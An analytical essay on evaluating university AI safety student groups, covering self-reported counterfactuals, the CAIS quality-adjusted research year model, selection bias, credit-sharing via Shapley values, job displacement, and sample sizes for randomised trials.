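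Running a group may matter more than attending one. Four of the nine people (Wu, Brewer, Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, who founded the AI conference The Curve) had started, led or helped to run a group at university. In 2020, Open Philanthropy also found that a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, and some said this role was an important part of the group's effect on them. Much of the benefit may therefore go to a few organisers, and a student who only takes an eight-week course is unlikely to have Wu's experience.

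People also enter the field by other routes. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, does not mention a group. Someone gave him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university, and he credits people he looked up to, grants that made changing careers feel financially responsible, and MATS, without which he says Apollo would not exist.

### Whether people can judge what would have happened

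These accounts depend on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done, and economists have tested how good such guesses are. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) uses randomised experiments from three American employment programmes to estimate how much each programme helped different kinds of participant. It then checks whether the people helped most were also more likely to say the programme had helped them. In two of the programmes there was essentially no relationship. In the third there was a modest one, mainly among older participants, possibly because of the wording of the survey question.

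In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2020), a paper on one of the three programmes, the same economists found that participants gave the programme more credit if they had received more help, were doing well afterwards, or had seen their situation improve since joining. These are reasonable but unreliable clues to its effect, because some people would have done well anyway. Everyone in the 2026 post is doing well, and most had a lot of contact with a group or programme, so they would probably give it generous credit even if its effect had been small.

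McKenzie (2016), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, found this kind of overestimate among entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. He asked winners how they would have done without the prize, and other entrants how they would have done with it. Winners overestimated how much the prize had improved their chances of running a business and helped their firms grow. Entrants who had not won also greatly overestimated how much it would have helped their firms grow.

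These results may not fully apply to choosing a field, which is different from finding work or running a business. A person who had never heard of AI safety before joining a group can report that fairly reliably. Memory can also make a group's effect look too small because, as Rose notes, people may remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were. If Kaufman was less worried about AI at school than he remembers, the group changed his mind more than he thinks.

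The accounts are most trustworthy about events, such as who suggested an application, who was at the retreat, and which job offers someone had. Wu remembers that people told him to apply, but he can only guess whether he would have applied without them. It is unusually clear what Nanda would otherwise have done, because he nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. He instead spent a year on three AI safety internships, and by the end he could see realistic jobs in the field. His account makes it likely that something redirected him from finance, but he divides the credit among his friends from Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and the internships.

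## Models that turn career outcomes into cost-effectiveness

A funder needs to know whether the money spent on a student group could have done more elsewhere, even if the number of careers the group changed is known exactly. The most detailed public attempt to answer this is *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), which uses models built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. It estimates that a well-funded group at a top university produces slightly less safety research per dollar than paying an outstanding scientist, and less than half as much as paying undergraduates to do research.

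The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They date from July 2023, before most of today's student groups existed, and nobody appears to have published an update. The method is still useful because it requires numerical estimates of things that a placement count leaves vague, such as the quality and timing of the research.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The model's unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness means making AI models hard to fool with inputs designed to trick them.)

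Research by other people or on other topics is weighted differently. A professor's year is worth ten scientist-years, and a year from an engineer or a PhD student is worth a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours planted in a model, counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and topics that CAIS thinks have little to do with safety count as zero. So a PhD student of average ability who spends this year on trojans, at half of peak productivity, produces about 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 QARYs.

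The model adds this up over 60 years from the start of the programme:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the weight given to each type of job. A programme's benefit is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

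The modellers start with a simple example of a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and then has 58 years to work. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so counts as 0.02 of one. They would work on adversarial robustness if the programme ran and on something irrelevant if it didn't. Every other weight is 1.

- With the programme: 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each
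- Without it: 0.02 × 58 × 0 = 0
- Total benefit: 10 × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs
- Cost-effectiveness: 11.6 ÷ 0.2 = 58 QARYs per million dollars

In this example, all of the programme's benefit comes from changing what the scientists work on, since it doesn't make anyone more likely to become a scientist. A student group that counts job titles could easily miss this benefit.

The example also leaves out the full model's time discount. The modellers treat research as worth 20% less for each year it is delayed, so research in *t* years is worth 0.8ᵗ as much as research today. With this discount, the 58 years from graduation to retirement are worth only 2.9 years of research today, and the example's 58 QARYs per million dollars would fall to about 2.9.

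### A student group costing $350,000

The student group in the model is a hypothetical blend of groups like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Of its $350,000 cost, $68,000 is fixed and the rest grows with the number of students. The modellers counted only students new to the group that year, about a third of those they expected to have meaningful contact with it. They then added their assumptions in stages.

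| Assumptions added | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 180 | 520 |
| Chance of becoming a researcher, and type of job | 170 | 470 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 980 | 2,800 |
| Productivity, staying in AI, and time discount | 50 | 140 |

The first stage gives every student the 1.16 QARYs from the simple example, so a total of 180 QARYs implies about 155 new students, at a cost of roughly $2,300 each.

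The second stage replaces the flat 2% with a series of steps. A student has to pursue technical safety seriously, for instance by getting a research internship, and then find a position at a renowned research institution, either directly or after a PhD at a top university. The total barely changes and equals what three research scientists would produce over 58 years. Because a professor counts as ten scientists, a 30% chance of producing one extra professor would be worth about the same.

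Adjusting for ability and relevance then multiplies the total by nearly six. The modellers assumed that the group's undergraduates have average ability and its PhD students 1.5 times the average, so most of the increase comes from members' choice of topics. The last stage divides the total by about 20, mostly because so much of the research is years away.

The model's final results put the group in the middle of the programmes it covers.

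| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One outstanding scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One outstanding PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

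CAIS showed no obvious bias towards its own teaching, since its summer course, which it had already discontinued, ranked second from last.

The stipends' lead over student groups is less useful to a funder than it looks. The stipends went to undergraduates who already had a safety research opportunity, which some might have found through a student group. A $50,000 programme may also run out of suitable applicants long before it can spend a million dollars.

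If safety funders end up paying the student groups' alumni, the comparison with the scientist is too favourable to the groups, because the scientist's $500,000 covers research while the group's $350,000 covers only recruitment and teaching. If a safety funder later paid for just one scientist-year at the same price, the group's figure would fall from 140 to about 59 QARYs per million dollars. This problem doesn't arise if universities or companies pay the salaries and would otherwise have paid the same people to do irrelevant research.

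### Who chose the numbers

The model calculates the group's benefit using the chance that a member becomes a researcher and the chance that the same person would have become one without the group. The write-up charts its assumptions about both, and CAIS documents the inputs in a separate spreadsheet. The inputs came from surveys of anonymous practitioners and the judgement of CAIS staff, who also decided how relevant each research topic was.

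*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of its assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". The modellers then adjusted them to fit together and to reflect differences of opinion between CAIS and the practitioners. They also redefined some inputs after the practitioners had answered. One commenter asked which of the important numbers came from CAIS's own views and which from evidence such as feedback surveys, and where the weights for jobs and ability came from. No one appears to have replied to these questions.

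Relevance is the input that matters most. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views of it could lead to results that differ by a factor of a thousand. A range that wide, centred on the student group's 140, would run from about 4 to about 4,400 QARYs per million dollars. Someone who thinks that trojans research is a dead end, or that only one neglected topic matters, could therefore accept all the facts about members' careers and still reach a very different estimate of student groups' cost-effectiveness.

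The modellers also varied less controversial inputs. When they raised and lowered the gap in value between scientists and other research staff by a factor of about three, the student group's cost-effectiveness changed by a similar factor, probably because so much of its value comes from PhD students, whom the model counts as a tenth of a scientist each. No other combination of input and programme produced a change that large.

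The same check varied graduates' assumed chance of getting a research job by only about a third in either direction. That range is much too narrow for student groups, because the Georgia Tech group's placement rate for a single year varies threefold depending only on who counts as a member.

Commenters were most puzzled by the two baselines. One asked how paying one scientist for a year could be worth more than 80 years of research, and was told that the scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic with ten times the standard relevance. Together these give 100 QARYs, before small deductions for time and productivity. The same multipliers apply to the PhD student, whose total is much lower because they are half as productive as at their peak and count as a tenth of a scientist.

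The model therefore compares fairly ordinary students with an extraordinary scientist. If the scientist had average ability, they would produce about 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group would be eight times as cost-effective. Picking an unusually good scientist is easier than picking out a future one in an introductory course, because a funder can read a working scientist's papers. But the modellers doubted that anyone could predict large differences in ability in advance, so it seems generous to assume that a funder could reliably find a scientist ten times as good as average.

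A later commenter looked for the factor of ten in the published code and could not find it. Every ability setting in the input files was 1, and the code printed an average of 1 for each programme. This comment has no visible reply either. The commenter may have missed where the code applies the factor, but an outsider could not easily confirm the baseline.

### When the research happens

The student group's rank among the four student programmes depends on the discount rate, which is how much less a funder values research the later it happens. The group ranks first at a very high discount rate and ties for last at a very low one. The other three programmes mostly serve people who are years away from doing research, but student groups at top universities also include PhD students, who are already doing it.

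At a 20% annual discount rate, an undergraduate who finishes a PhD eight years from now and then does research for the rest of their life produces the equivalent of 0.75 years of research today, even if they are at their peak throughout. That is less than the value of equally good research done over the coming year.

The modellers justified the 20% by arguing that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers have an outsized influence. A field with three researchers gains far more from one extra person than a field with 300. They thought 30% was also plausible, especially for anyone who expects powerful AI soon. Others disagreed because they thought the most valuable safety research would need more advanced models than those available at the time.

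Since 2023, far more advanced models have become available to study, which leaves less reason to wait for them, and the field has grown, which weakens the case for any one newcomer. Taken literally, a constant 20% discount makes a year of research today worth about half as much as a year of research in July 2023.

The discount also makes it much more valuable to help someone start safety research sooner. If a student starts in 18 months instead of two years and retires at the same time, the extra six months add less than 1% to an undiscounted career. With the 20% discount, they are worth 12% as much as redirecting a student. BlueDot judged that its 2022 course had redirected 20 people and accelerated 85. If each of the 85 started six months sooner, the benefit would equal that of redirecting about ten people, so leaving it out would miss a third of the course's benefit.

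People who start useful work quickly are worth more for the same reason. If Kairos is right that its most promising participants now become useful within five to nine months, someone who starts after nine months is worth about five times as much as an equally able person who starts after eight years. The 2023 model would probably undervalue such a person if it included a PhD before they started. But many ordinary members of student groups will still take years to become useful.

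### Careers that count for nothing

The QARY measures only technical research. A member who drafts AI legislation, advises a government or runs a safety organisation adds no QARYs, so a group focused on policy could score zero even if its work was excellent. Of the places the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative named, the state House of Representatives, two think tanks and the Horizon fellowship would probably all count as zero. So would Parv Mahajan's job as chief of staff at METR.

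The modellers acknowledged leaving out other benefits, and measuring one thing at a time is reasonable. But a funder might use the result to choose between groups. A group could then raise its score by steering members away from policy jobs in Washington and towards machine learning PhDs, even if they were better suited to policy.

Capabilities work also appears to count as zero, since the lowest relevance mentioned in the write-up is for research with little connection to safety. A student who joins a pretraining team at a frontier lab would therefore score the same as one who joins a bank. People who believe capabilities work is dangerous would want to give it a negative weight, which could greatly reduce the total for any group that sends many members to frontier labs.

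The formula also covers only the programme's participants. If a member takes a research post that a similar candidate would otherwise have filled, it counts the member's research towards the group's impact but subtracts nothing for the other candidate, who may find another safety job or leave the field. A group whose members win ten contested posts could therefore appear ten times as effective as one whose member creates a new post, even though the second group may have added more research.

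### Cost per researcher

A simpler measure is the amount a programme spends for each person it redirects into safety research:

cost per redirected person = cost per participant ÷ share of participants redirected

Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp spends roughly $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. With 5–10% of participants redirected, that is about $1,200–1,500 per participant. The student group in the CAIS model would cost more per student. Nobody has measured what share of new members a student group redirects, so the table uses a range of possible shares.

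| Share of new members redirected | People, out of 155 | Cost per redirected person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | $226,000 |
| 2% | 3.1 | $113,000 |
| 6% | 9.3 | $38,000 |
| 10% | 15.5 | $23,000 |

BlueDot estimated a rate of 6% for its 2022 course. At that rate, a student group costing $350,000 would cost somewhat more per redirected person than the camp, but still far less than the $500,000 that the CAIS model allows for a scientist-year. At 1%, it would cost nearly half that amount per redirected person. A volunteer-run group with a small budget could redirect far fewer people and still be cost-effective.

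This measure is easier to check than a QARY because it doesn't depend on opinions about which topics matter. But it counts a new researcher who writes one paper and leaves the same as one who works for 30 years, and it excludes the value of accelerating anyone's career. It also includes only the cost of recruitment, although someone whom a group redirects for $38,000 may then receive a funded place on a training programme and a long series of grants.

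The best recent figures for testing the model's assumptions come from Georgia Tech's group, which accepted 169 applicants in 2025–26, close to the model's 155 new students. The group's 15 placements are five times the three scientists implied by the model's second stage, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because a placement can be a temporary programme or a policy job and may not be due to the group. Some of the people now at MATS or on the Anthropic fellowship may become research scientists, so it is too early to tell whether the group will produce more or fewer than three.

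### Recruiting other people instead of doing research

Funders have continued to argue for this kind of work, but less formally. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* relies partly on what its author, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, calls the multiplier effect. If a safety researcher takes a little time away from research to persuade an equally talented friend to do safety research for life, and the friend agrees, the researcher nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. The author thinks many recent hires at organisations such as Redwood and METR would do more good by starting organisations that recruit and train others.

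This view is more enthusiastic than the CAIS model supports. In that model, funding a student group is slightly less cost-effective than funding an outstanding scientist, whereas the author once rated grants for recruitment and training well above technical grants. The author now thinks opportunities in technical research have improved significantly, which probably narrows the gap.

The multiplier depends heavily on timing. Suppose an organiser gives up one year of a 40-year research career to recruit a friend who would then do 40 years of equally good research. Without a discount, the year is worthwhile if it raises the friend's chance of entering the field by at least 2.5 percentage points. With the CAIS model's 20% discount, the increase must be at least 25 points if the friend starts a year from now. If the friend first needs eight years of study, even certain success would not make up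 for the lost year, and the organiser would have to recruit more than one person.

Most student organisers give up much less than a year of expert research. The model values a PhD student's research at a tenth of a scientist's. If an undergraduate's research has the same value, running the group for a year is worthwhile when it raises one person's chance of such an eight-year career by about 12 percentage points, or 12 people's chances by one point each.

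## Why the groups' own effect is hard to verify

Every estimate of what a student group achieves, including the one made for the Center for AI Safety, depends on a guess about what members would have done without the group. Comparing members with similar students who had no group could replace that guess with evidence, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a student AI safety group. Comparisons based on organisers' existing records would probably make the groups look more effective than they are.

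### Members who were already interested

Joseph Kostousov learned about AI safety in the last year of high school and later founded the University of Toronto's student group, according to the university's *Studying AI safety through student collaboration*. If Kostousov ends up working in the field, the group could count this as an alumni outcome, even though Kostousov was interested in AI safety before the group existed.

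Groups also attract students with unusually good prospects. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment advertised on the websites and mailing lists of advanced computer science and maths classes and asked well-connected students to recommend the programmes to their peers. Students who take those classes are more likely than most to become AI researchers, whether or not they join a reading group.

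A group can therefore look very effective without changing anyone's career. Imagine a university with 1,000 students, 50 of whom are keen on AI safety. One in five of the keen students will enter the field whatever happens, and nobody else will. A new group attracts 40 of the keen students and 60 others, but changes nobody's plans. Eight of its 100 members enter the field (8%), compared with two of the 900 non-members (0.2%), so members are 36 times as likely to enter.

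Organisers could compare members only with non-members who have the same degree and similar grades. That would account for differences in ability but not in keenness, which universities don't record. Students who applied to the group and did not get in are a much better comparison, because they were at least keen enough to apply.

### Members who stayed

A core member is usually someone who keeps attending. A student who loses interest in AI safety in second year stops coming, and by graduation the organisers no longer think of that student as a member. Lists of core members therefore overrepresent successes, because they leave out many of the students who lost interest.

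For example, 60 people might start a course and 12 of them become core members. Six of the 12 enter the field (50%), as do three of the 48 who left (6%). The core members' rate is about eight times higher, but if they are simply the people whose interest lasted, the same nine students might have entered the field without the group. A fair comparison would need non-members whose interest lasted just as long, and nobody keeps a list of them.

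The way organisers spend their time also makes a group's effect harder to verify. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative advises other groups to look for talented people during the introductory course and devote a lot of time to them. This may well be a good use of organisers' time, but it means the students who get the most attention are those whom organisers already expected to succeed. Their later success is therefore weak evidence that the attention helped.

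Counting only people who stay can also hide a group's successes. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside (2021) studied the introductory course run by Yale's effective altruism group. They pointed out that a participant might dislike the group's social atmosphere, leave, and still have a career that the course had influenced. That person would have counted as a failure on the study's measure of engagement, which ranked becoming the group's president highest.

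### Interest that rose everywhere

Applications to MATS fell from 1,184 in its sixth round to 878 in its seventh, then rose to 2,210 in its tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The news that drew applicants to Kairos's programmes included two developments that no student group caused: the Anthropic model Claude Mythos and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

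Applications to MATS grew two-and-a-half-fold over three rounds. If the number of people a group sent into the field grew by the same factor, from two in one year to five a few years later, the increase could reflect growing interest in the field rather than better teaching.

80,000 Hours accepts that the rise of language models explains some of the field's growth, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without people working to build it. That could be true. A student alarmed by the news may need a group to explain what to do, in which case rising interest makes groups more useful. Or the student may find a training programme online without a group's help. Rising interest also brings more competition for each opening, so a group that places the same number of people every year may be improving.

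### Several claims on one career

Ruth, the invented computer science student, joined her university's group, trained at MATS and took a job at a safety nonprofit. Suppose she had an even chance of reaching MATS without the group, but she needed both MATS and the nonprofit that created the job to end up in it. The group's counterfactual impact is then half a career, while MATS and the nonprofit each have an impact of one career. These impacts add up to two and a half careers, even though only one person's career is being counted.

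These claims can all be true. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* uses the example of Victoria, who gives $1 million to good animal charities after one organisation persuades her to pledge the money and another recommends where to send it. If any one of the three had been missing, the charities would have received nothing. Each can correctly say that it made a $1 million difference, but the charities received only $1 million in total. The claims can't be added up, because each compares what happened with a case in which only one party is missing.

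Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends dividing the credit instead. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order. A contributor's share is the average amount it adds on arrival:

share of contributor *i* = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, *v*(S) is what a set S of contributors would achieve without the others, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. In Ruth's case, the three contributors can arrive in six orders. The group adds something only in the two orders where it arrives last, and it adds half a career each time. Its share is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 6, or about 0.17.

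| | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Student group | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| MATS | 1 | 0.42 |
| Nonprofit | 1 | 0.42 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 (after rounding) |

The Shapley values add up correctly, but they measure fair shares of credit, while a funder deciding whether to support the group needs to know what would be lost by refusing. Suppose the funder values Ruth's career at $100,000, the group needs $30,000, and MATS and the nonprofit will continue either way. Refusing saves $30,000 but loses half the value of Ruth's career, or $50,000. A funder who relied on the group's Shapley value would count a benefit of only $17,000 and mistakenly turn the group down.

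The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders get more people vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies. Counting Ruth as a contributor to her own career, which seems reasonable, would lower every other share in the table.

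Counterfactual impact can still mislead a funder who pays for several stages. If MATS spent $40,000 on Ruth and the nonprofit spent $50,000, each of the three grants would look worthwhile on its own, but together they would cost $120,000 for a career worth $100,000. Coefficient Giving faces this problem because it supports both Kairos and MATS. It could avoid the problem by comparing the total cost of all the stages with the number of careers at the end, without dividing the credit between stages.

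### Whether someone else would have had the job

The nonprofit might have had another applicant as good as Ruth. Sempere gives the example of three equally good applicants for one job, none of whom has anything else to do. Whoever gets the job has a counterfactual impact of zero, because either of the others would have done it equally well. In practice, a new hire adds the difference between their work and the runner-up's, plus the value of whatever the runner-up does instead.

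How much this matters depends on whether employers lack good applicants or openings. For junior technical researchers, they seem to lack openings. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Employers responded by hiring only people who could work with little supervision. Some larger organisations could have taken more staff but had internal limits on headcount. One more promising graduate makes little difference to these employers.

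*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 advertised roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and excludes frontier labs and unadvertised jobs.

Good applicants are scarcer outside research. Kairos and Constellation describe competent generalists, such as programme managers and chiefs of staff, as one of the field's largest gaps. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only a few. The shortage may be worst among grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would usually sit unspent without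 that hire. All four organisations were advertising a residency, an event or a job when they wrote this, but their accounts agree.

A student group that produces good programme managers therefore probably adds more per placement than one that produces junior researchers. Most groups recruit from computer science departments, which steers their members towards the more crowded jobs. Even in those jobs, displacement is rarely complete. The runner-up for Ruth's job may take another safety job and displace a third person, and the chain could end with someone leaving the field or with a funder creating a new post. Nobody appears to have traced one of these chains.

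A group could at least adjust its placement count for what people would have done anyway. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), a nonprofit that helps people find work at animal charities, defines one unit as causing a top candidate to appear out of nowhere and take an average job at an effective charity. Someone who would have found similar work without its help counts for much less than one unit. After interviewing people who had taken its course and then found relevant jobs, it estimated that the course had produced five units so far. The adjustment relies on guesses, including the interviewees' own, but an adjusted count of five is more informative to a funder than a longer list of names.

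### What defenders of the groups reply

Defenders can accept that most members were already interested and still think the groups matter, because many people who worry about AI never act on it. In the example of 1,000 students, a group that raised its 40 keen members' chance of entering the field from 20% to 40% would add eight people, all of whom were interested before they joined. Members' prior interest makes it unfair to compare them with other students, but it does not show that the groups have no effect.

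People already concerned about AI may need encouragement at the right moment. Adam Kaufman, for example, had worried about AI for years before he joined Harvard's group. Kairos, which runs short in-person workshops, considers them the best way it knows to move people who have already come across AI safety into full-time work. It has not published a comparison to support this, but it has seen many people at that stage. At Yale, McCurdy and Woodside noticed that a couple of people the group had barely accepted became some of its most engaged members. If organisers can't tell in advance whom encouragement will affect, they have a reason to offer it widely.

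Speed also matters if little time remains before AI becomes very powerful. If useful work is possible for only four more years, a student who starts after one year contributes three years of it, compared with one year for a student who starts after three. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expected AI to overtake top experts around 2028 and would already put less effort into beginners, because AI systems may be better researchers by the time beginners are ready. Another commenter replied that little of the field's impact comes from research, and that newcomers who use AI well don't need five years of experience.

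Acceleration is even harder to verify than redirection. If a group gets ten people into the field two years early, a count taken five years later may include the same ten people as it would have without the group. An evaluator would need to know when each member and each person in the comparison group started.

Combining imperfect sources helps most when their errors are unrelated. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* combines an argument about the multiplier effect with surveys and many individual conversations, and defenders can argue that such a combination is good enough to act on. But the counts, surveys and personal accounts here mostly come from people who stayed in the field, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

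But funders can make some decisions without a precise estimate. A funder who would pay $200,000 for one additional career should give $10,000 to a volunteer-run group if the grant has more than a 5% chance of producing one. Many sceptics would accept that the chance is that high. For a group costing $350,000 a year, the same funder would need nearly two additional careers every year, and could reasonably ask for better evidence first.

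### Applicants just above and below the line

Selective courses already create a comparison group. If organisers score their applicants and accept the top 80, the people ranked 80th and 81st are probably very similar, but only one of them gets a place. Tracking the careers of applicants just above and just below the cutoff would therefore give an estimate of the effect of getting in. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

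Researchers have used this approach for other early-career programmes. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* used the evaluation committee's rankings for a Dutch grant that sends new researchers abroad for up to two years. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, studied people who applied for American biomedical fellowships between 1996 and 2008 and found that winning one improved later research careers. Both projects had a national funder's records of rejected applicants, which a student group would have to keep for itself.

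The Yale analysis is the closest anyone has come to verifying a student group's effect. It tested whether applicants' interview scores predicted how engaged they later became. Interviewers scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the group admitted roughly the top 15 each time. McCurdy and Woodside later ranked the people in four rounds by engagement and compared this with their ranking by score. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. The group withdrew its earlier advice to be selective.

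Commenters objected that the analysis covered only people who had been good enough to get in. One compared it to concluding that basketball teams should stop looking for tall players because height doesn't predict pay among professionals. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. Each ranking also included at most 17 people, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. The result makes it plausible that people just above and just below Yale's admission cutoff were alike, but it doesn't show whether the course helped those who took it. The group knew of only about three rejected applicants who later became involved, and all of them had reapplied and taken the course.

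MATS has better records. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026) reports that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round, and that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork. This makes it hard to pick the best people, but it helps an evaluator because luck decides much of who gets in. In its summer 2026 round, MATS (2026) made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. Tracking the careers of those 63 would be a cheap way to learn how much the programme adds.

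The comparison would be imperfect. Each mentor or research team ranked its own applicants, so MATS has many cut-offs instead of one. Rejected applicants also reapply: MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) found that about 26% of applicants had applied before. Some applicants just below the cut-off in one round will therefore participate in the next, which makes the programme's effect look smaller than it is. The comparison also measures the effect only on borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants may benefit more or less.

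### Drawing lots for places

Random admission would give more convincing evidence. Organisers would reject unsuitable applicants, then draw lots among the rest, so that those who won and lost the draw would differ only by chance. A commenter on the Yale analysis suggested something close to this. UBC's group could have done it in its first term, when it had to turn away 26 applicants anyway. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative calls its selection "noisy", so it might not lose much talent by holding a lottery among its plausible applicants.

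The closest thing to a trial of a student group's course comes from animal advocacy. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two randomised trials, one of a nine-week online course and one of hour-long careers calls. The course taught effective altruism, animal advocacy and career strategy, and Animal Advocacy Careers likened it to the courses run by local effective altruism groups. The organisation offered the course to 161 of 321 applicants and a call to 68 of 134. It emailed the others to apologise that it could not help them.

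Six months later, people who had been offered either service reported more promising changes on several measures than those who had been turned away, although their attitudes had not changed. However, many people in both trials did not answer the second survey, and more of them had been turned away than offered a place. People who still answer a survey from an organisation that rejected them may be unusually committed or otherwise unusual, so the two groups were no longer comparable. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

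Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. This avoided most of the missing data that surveys leave, and participants could not exaggerate to please the organisers. The results looked promising, but the ratings were subjective and most people had not had time to change jobs. A commenter recommended using a rater who didn't know who had been offered a place, and paying people enough to answer a later survey.

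After its analysis, Yale's group planned to accept everyone above a basic standard and, if it ran out of room, to guarantee the qualified applicants it couldn't fit a place in a later round. A student group with this policy could run a trial for only one term, because the comparison group would then take the course too. Some applicants who weren't selected would also take a free online course, which would probably make the measured effect smaller. The trial would still be valid, because this is part of what would have happened without the group.

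### Universities before and after a group

A course is only part of what a group does. To measure the effect of everything else, such as friendships, retreats and the experience of running the group, an evaluator would have to compare whole universities. Counting how many students enter AI safety before and after a group starts is not enough, because interest is rising everywhere. But subtracting the change at similar universities without a group removes the general rise:

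effect = (after − before, with a new group) − (after − before, without one)

If universities with new groups went from two entrants a year to seven, and other universities went from two to five, the estimated effect of a group would be two people a year. That estimate would be wrong if groups tend to start where interest was already rising faster, which seems likely because a group needs a founder.

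The AI Safety Seeding Initiative could avoid this problem. It has published a list of 36 American universities and colleges where it wants to find founders, including Duke, Howard and Grinnell. If it chose 18 at random to approach first and waited two years before actively recruiting at the others, student enthusiasm would not determine which universities came first. It does not appear to have planned this, and it welcomes founders from anywhere, so some of the later universities would get groups before it recruited there. The evaluator should still compare all 18 early universities with all 18 later ones, including those where the search for a founder failed.

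Even this might not detect a useful effect. Suppose each university normally sends two graduates a year into the field, which may be generous for a small college, and a group adds one more each year. Over two years, the later universities would produce about 72 entrants. The early ones would produce 108 if every approach led to a group, and the evaluator would usually detect a difference that large. If only half the approaches worked, the early universities would produce 90, and the evaluator would probably miss the effect. Most new members would also need a few years to graduate, so the Initiative would have to delay its work at half the universities for longer than two years or accept a partial answer.

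### How many students a trial would need

Few people enter AI safety even from a good course, so a trial needs a lot of applicants. Suppose 5% would enter the field without a place on the course and 10% would with one. The usual standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is approximately:

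n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

A slightly more exact formula gives 435, or 870 people in total. The table shows the same calculation for other effects and compares the totals with the 58 people who applied to UBC's course in its first term.

| Share entering the field, without and with a place | People in each arm | Terms like UBC's first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 5 |
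| 5% and 10% | 435 | 15 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,210 | 76 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,160 | 281 |

If UBC's group had divided its 58 applicants at random, it could have expected one or two people in one arm to enter the field and about three in the other. Chance alone often produces a difference that small. UBC had another 26 applicants in its second term, so at that year's rate it would need more than ten years to reach 870 applicants. Georgia Tech's group, with 359 applications in 2025–26, would need about two and a half years.

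These totals assume that everyone who gets a place attends. If half of them didn't, the course would raise the share entering the field from 5% to 7.5% instead of 10%, and each arm would need about 1,470 people. The evaluator can't drop the absentees from the analysis, because they are probably less keen than the people who attended, and nobody can identify their equivalents in the other arm.

Organisers could get an answer sooner by measuring a more common outcome. If the course raised the share of applicants who won a place on a training programme such as SPAR within a year from 20% to 40%, a trial would need only 82 people in each arm. UBC's group could run a trial of that size in two years. But a training place is a much weaker outcome than a job, and a course might help people win places without helping any of them stay in the field.

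A trial that measures careers would therefore have to combine many groups. Twenty groups with 44 suitable applicants each would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who enter the field, and Kairos now supports more than 100 organisers each semester. Each group should hold a lottery among its own applicants, so that students at MIT aren't compared with students at a university where fewer would enter the field anyway.

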